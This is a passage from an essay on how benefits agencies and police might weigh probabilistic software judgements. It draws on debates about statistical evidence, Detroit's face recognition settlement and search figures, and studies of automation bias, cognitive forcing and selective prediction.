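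In *Against Legal Probabilism*, Smith gives an argument that doesn't need a definition of individual evidence. During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop, and only one has paid. Each is 99% likely to be a thief. If a court convicts one person on that basis, it has to convict them all, because the evidence against each is identical. It would then knowingly convict an innocent person, so Smith concludes that it should acquit all 100. Smith accepts that every legal system convicts some innocent people by mistake, but thinks doing so knowingly is morally different.

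This distinction looks weaker when a program judges people in bulk. Suppose an agency penalises 230 claimants, each of whom has an independent 99% probability of having lied. The chance that at least one of them is honest is about 90%, and the agency can calculate this in advance. Smith's argument requires certainty that someone is innocent, so it doesn't strictly apply, but it is hard to see why the difference between 90% and 100% should matter so much.

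Other theorists argue that a high enough probability is sufficient for a verdict. Smith describes a thought experiment, adapted from David Enoch, Talia Fisher and Levi Spectre, in which parents choose a justice system for their children. One system refuses to convict on statistics alone, and the other is more accurate. Choosing the less accurate system seems perverse, especially since courts already accept eyewitnesses who are wrong more often than many statistics. *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (Krauss 2022) also defends verdicts based on statistics.

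Ross points out that refusing to act on statistics also harms people. Sometimes we know that one of several companies injured someone but not which one, and rejecting statistics would leave the injured person without compensation. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California court used drug makers' market shares to assign liability for a patient's cancer.

The benefits agency can act sensibly without settling the dispute about bare statistics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Dale Nance argues that a verdict against someone requires reasonably complete evidence, meaning everything a conscientious investigation would be expected to find. That doesn't fully solve the rodeo puzzle, where there may be nothing more to find, but it fits the benefits note well because nobody has phoned the claimant. Requiring independent support makes the agency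 look for the missing evidence.

### When the belief itself may be a wrong

Basu argues in *Radical Moral Encroachment* that moral stakes can raise the standard of evidence for believing something about a person, even if nobody acts on the belief. Basu's example is a social club with 500 guests, five of whom are black, and 50 staff, all of whom are black. A member sees a well-dressed black man and assumes he works there. Since 50 of the 55 black people there are staff, the assumption has a 91% chance of being true. Most people would plan their weekend around a 90% chance of rain, but Basu thinks the member still wrongs the man, because a belief about a person risks wronging them as well as being false.

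Philosophers call this view moral encroachment. Its opponents include evidentialists, who hold that only considerations of evidence and truth determine whether a belief is justified. Gardiner criticises moral encroachment from an evidentialist position in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*.

The disagreement makes little difference to the penalty, because L1 already includes the harm to an honest claimant. It matters more for a note that nobody has acted on. On Basu's view, an official whose evidence supports 60% confidence that a claimant lied may wrong the claimant just by concluding that they did. Writing "60%" instead of "deliberately" should partly satisfy both sides, since it reports the strength of the evidence without asserting that the claimant lied.

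The choice of evidence can also be unfair. On Jorgensen's interpretation, the right to be treated as an individual allows statistical predictions if people can anticipate which facts will count against them and act to avoid them, but it rules out relying on characteristics they didn't choose. That right would probably allow the use of an income mismatch, since a claimant can check the form before sending it, but clearly not the nationality data in the Dutch tax authority's risk profiles.

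### Detroit's rules and the fall in searches

Detroit has tried both notices and conditions. Its 2019 policy limited face recognition to violent crimes and home invasions, described a match as only a lead, and required an analyst and a supervisor to approve each match. Police wrongfully arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, while those rules were in force. That August, the police chief announced that officers would need evidence from a source other than face recognition that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime (Fortune, 2024).

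The strictest rules came from a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested over a theft from a shop. An employee had picked him from six photographs, although the employee had not been there during the theft. The city settled on 28 June 2024, according to ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) sets out the main terms:

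- Police can't hold a line-up based only on a match. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.
- A match plus a line-up is never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other steps that establish probable cause, and two supervisors must sign.
- Forms must record the quality of the picture and how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database but did not come up as a match.
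- If prosecutors charge anyone, they must receive the forms.
- A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The count of missed photographs is particularly useful. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the software matches only one, the other five are evidence against the match. A detective who saw only the match would not know about them.

These terms cover most of what attributable inference requires. The detective and supervisors are responsible for the decision, the forms record its origin, and the other steps provide independent support. The terms don't include a tested probability that the match is right.

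BridgeDetroit, a local news site, and Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* give the number of searches:

| Year | Searches | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 2019 policy |
| 2021 | 136 | 2019 policy |
| 2023 | 100 | Tighter rules announced in August |
| 2024 | 28 | Settlement in June, new policies in August |
| 2025 | 9 | First full year under the new policies |

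Searches fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025, and the department credits the stricter policies. The settlement can't be the only cause, because 2024 was already half over when the city signed it. The chief's earlier announcement, the lawsuits and the bad publicity may all have contributed. Detroit had no comparison city, so nobody can separate these effects.

The fall in searches doesn't show that wrongful arrests fell too. The department has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. It has finished the audit of past warrants that the settlement required, but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, whereas about 60% of the 2020 requests produced a possible match. It is unclear whether any crimes went unsolved as a result. Still, judging by the numbers, officers seem to have changed their behaviour once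 they had to produce other evidence, which the 2019 warning had not reliably achieved.

### Judging before seeing the program's answer

Another kind of condition requires officials to form their own view before they see the program's output. The clearest reason for this comes from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* reviews. Radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

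Designers use the term "cognitive forcing" for interfaces that interrupt this kind of acceptance, for example by hiding the program's answer until the user has entered their own. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such designs reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than explanations did. But people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. The designs also helped most those who enjoy effortful thinking, and an agency can't assume that its caseworkers do.

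Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. Predicting violence is closer to judging intent than most tasks are, so this result is discouraging for the benefits office.

Giving people narrower questions may work better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested ways of helping people answer 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the model's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. There was no such gap when people answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. A caseworker could decide whether the claimant understood the form, and whether the employer's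 dates are right, before seeing the word "deliberate".

The program must not see the official's view either. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians received an AI's diagnoses either before or after giving their own. Among the 29 cases checked of each kind, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% when the AI answered first and 48% when it had read the clinician's view. An official who took that agreement as confirmation would be counting their own view twice.

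Courts can have the same problem. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided a case and then asked a language model to justify the decision. The judges formed their view first, but the model's reasons could not test that view because the model had been asked to justify it. The paper recommends interfaces that store the outputs and show several answers side by side. For the benefits note, the agency could run the program first, seal the result and open it only after the official has written down their own view.

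### Letting the program decline

An agency could also have the program withhold any judgement below a set confidence level. This works well on tasks with known answers. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that dropping the 10% of outputs with the lowest estimated confidence raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on average across 36 test settings. In one set of programming problems, 28% of answers in the lowest tenth by confidence were right, compared with 98% in the highest tenth.

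Those figures cover the program's output but not how people handle the cases it leaves to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians treating patients in written case descriptions. Each patient had severe breathing trouble with up to three causes, and the AI gave a score for each cause. One group saw all the scores. For the other group, the system hid the wrong scores and a few right ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

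On the conditions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians working without it chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Seeing the AI's wrong scores reduced this to 50%. Hiding those scores recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians then missed significantly more conditions that needed treatment, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. They had all confirmed beforehand that a hidden score didn't mean the AI thought the patient was healthy. Some may have read it that way anyway, though the experiment can't establish this.

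The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A real program would have to rely on its own confidence ratings and would fail to hide some wrong scores that it had rated as confident.

In a benefits office, the same reaction would mean more missed cases of deceit and perhaps fewer wrongful penalties. An agency that considers a wrongful penalty nine times as bad as a missed case might accept that. With a 90% threshold, the program could not write "deliberately" based on a 60% estimate, and would report only the observed fact that the two figures differ.

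### Objections to labelling

One objection is that officials will treat a label as permission to rely on a judgement they would otherwise have questioned. In the lie-detection experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people who asked for a prediction usually accepted it when it accused someone of lying, which supports this worry. But *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports the opposite error, so the effect probably depends on the setting, and an agency would have to test it on its own staff. Requiring independent support limits the damage in either case, because an official needs evidence besides the labelled judgement before imposing a penalty.

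Numbers can also give a false impression of precision. In the 1960s, Los Angeles prosecutors charged a couple, Janet and Malcolm Collins, with robbery. A mathematician multiplied assumed frequencies for features such as a beard, a ponytail and a yellow convertible, and told the jury that only one couple in 12 million would have them all. The jury convicted them, but California's Supreme Court reversed Malcolm's conviction in 1968 because the features were not independent and nobody had a reliable source for the frequencies. Laurence Tribe warned three years later that formulas and decimal points could make jurors see their role as mechanical.

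The Collins case also supports stating numbers. The court could find the mistake only because the prosecution had put its arithmetic on the record, and a judgement that just says "deliberately" gives a court no arithmetic to check. An agency can guard against false precision by requiring the low end of a range to pass the threshold. Of the two offices in the earlier example that wrote "60%", the one with 2,000 closed cases would pass a 50% test and the one with 20 would fail.

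Recording guesses could also build up a file of suspicions. If the program writes a note about every mismatch, an honest claimant who makes a few mistakes may accumulate several notes, each properly labelled, and the next official may conclude that the suspicions have some basis. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often this happens. On Basu's view, such a file may wrong people even if nobody reads it.

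Deleting the notes outright can deprive people of evidence, as Dutch parents found when they needed old documents to contest the mark for intent. Detroit's forms are also worth keeping, because the defence may be able to obtain them from prosecutors and use them to challenge a match. A reasonable compromise would be to remove a note from the working file once the claimant has explained the mismatch, and keep a sealed copy that only the claimant, a court or an auditor can open. Notes should also expire if nobody follows them up.

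The best-supported objection is that approval becomes routine. Detroit police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that the policy they adopted after Williams's arrest already included three independent sign-offs. That policy did not prevent Woodruff's arrest. An agency also can't rely on reviewers to notice when they need to be careful. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy.

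Adding more signatures is unlikely to solve this. Detroit's settlement requires the detective to write down the other evidence, which is harder to do without thinking. It also helps that two supervisors had at most nine searches to consider in 2025, whereas Helen Price has 230 notes a week. If she has eight hours a week for 15-minute phone calls, she can properly check 32 notes. If the labels were a condition of use, the agency could act on at most those 32 each week. It would have to hire more staff or drop the weaker cases, and could not clear the rest by having her sign faster.

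The last objection is that delay harms people too. Michigan's state police, whose system other departments use, argue that banning face recognition would lengthen investigations and put the public at greater risk. In Jabbour's study, clinicians missed treatments that patients needed when the AI gave no prediction. In a benefits office, an overpayment that continues for months leaves even an honest claimant with a larger debt.

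The threshold formula already allows for urgency. If missing a case is four times as bad as a mistaken intervention, the threshold falls to 20%, so police could warn a possible victim on evidence too weak to justify an arrest. An agency could also act provisionally, with an automatic end date and no recorded finding of intent. In the claimant's case, it could keep paying the undisputed part of the benefit and hold back the £300 until somebody has phoned. If that took two weeks, an honest claimant would be without the £300 for that time, and a dishonest one would gain nothing from the delay.
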